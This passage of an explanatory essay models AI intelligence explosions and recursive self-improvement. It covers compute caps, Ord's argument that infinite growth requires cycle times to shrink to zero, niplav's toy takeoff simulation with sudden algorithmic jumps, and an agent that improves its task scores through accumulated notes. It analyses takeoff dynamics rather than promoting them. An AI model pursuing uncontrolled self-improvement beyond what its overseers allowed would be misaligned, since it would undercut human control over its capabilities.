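Computing power sets another limit. Suppose the agent with *g* = 2 can run at most 10,000 times as many tasks as it did at the start. It grows exponentially for 4.6 years, until it reaches 10,000 lessons. After that, the flow is constant, so the next doubling takes 18 months and the one after that takes six years.

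Whitfill and Wu reach a related conclusion about research. If a fixed supply of computers caps useful research effort, progress can explode only if past discoveries make new ones so much easier to find that growth accelerates even with constant research effort. Under that condition, human researchers alone could cause an explosion, so it would not depend on automating them.

Explosive growth also cannot continue as the equation describes. At *g* = 3, the doubling times are six months, three months, six weeks and so on. They add up to a year, at which point the equation predicts infinitely many lessons. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can only become infinite in this way if the time per cycle of the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, growth can be faster than exponential but cannot become infinite by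 a fixed date.

The difference is large even with short delays. Suppose the copies at *g* = 3 pool their lessons once a month, and the flow of tasks increases only then. Starting from 100 lessons, they have about 530 after a year, when the continuous equation has already reached infinity. Six months later they have about 41,000. The number of lessons still explodes, but later than the equation predicts.

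Ord considers it very unlikely that these delays can disappear. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but improving how developers train the model takes months, and replacing the machines that make chips could take decades. The quick loops can run many times while the slow ones run once, but Ord expects the quick ones to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. The same may be true of an agent that rewrites its notes every few minutes while its underlying model stays the same.

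An infinite value can also describe a limited ability. Ord gives the example of measuring an AI by how long it works between mistakes. This measure becomes infinite when the AI stops making mistakes on the tasks in question, but its success rate only rises to 100%. An agent that has learned all the lessons in one job would score infinity on this measure and might still be useless at another job.

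### A simulation with sudden jumps

The model's curves are smooth because it treats every lesson as a small, equal gain. niplav's simulation in *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* instead assumes that one discovery can transform the AI that makes it. The AI searches for better algorithms, and the quality of its current algorithm determines how widely it can search.

The simulation represents algorithms as points on a grid. Each point has a value for intelligence, which niplav assigned with a method for generating artificial mountain landscapes. The AI starts at a random point and repeats three steps:

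1. Its computing resources grow by 0.1%.
2. It moves to the best neighbouring point, if that is better than its own.
3. It searches a block of points around it and moves to the best one. A more intelligent AI searches a larger block.

An AI on a small peak finds nothing better nearby, so it improves only as its resources grow. Eventually its search reaches a higher peak, and its intelligence jumps. The new algorithm then lets it search further, so it may find another peak. In one run, the second jump made the AI about 16 times as intelligent.

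The author ran the simulation once in each of 14 landscapes, for 2,048 rounds. After the first round, the AI made at least one jump in nine landscapes (one jump in four of them, two in another four and three in one) and none in the other five. In all 14, the AI could use its intelligence to search for more intelligence, but this feedback did not guarantee a jump, because the landscape also had to contain a much better algorithm within reach.

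These results are weak evidence about real AI. Each landscape had only one run, and niplav thinks one of the 14 runs is probably invalid. The largest landscape had 43 million points, far fewer than the number of possible programs. Real algorithms also do not sit on a grid with similar ones side by side. Most would be useless, whereas the mountain method gives most points a moderate value. The settings capped those values at 256, so one AI that went from 11 to 246 in three rounds had almost no room left to improve. In a later comment, niplav no longer endorsed the work much.

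The simulation is still a useful correction to the smooth model, because an agent's success at a particular task may depend on the last lesson it lacks, even though its average progress depends on many. Zhu and colleagues saw this when they followed three tasks through successive steps of practice. RSIAgent's notes grew gradually, but its score could jump when it solved a remaining problem. By the eighth step, the agent scored full marks for editing a video and booking a railway seat, and 80% for repairing a presentation.
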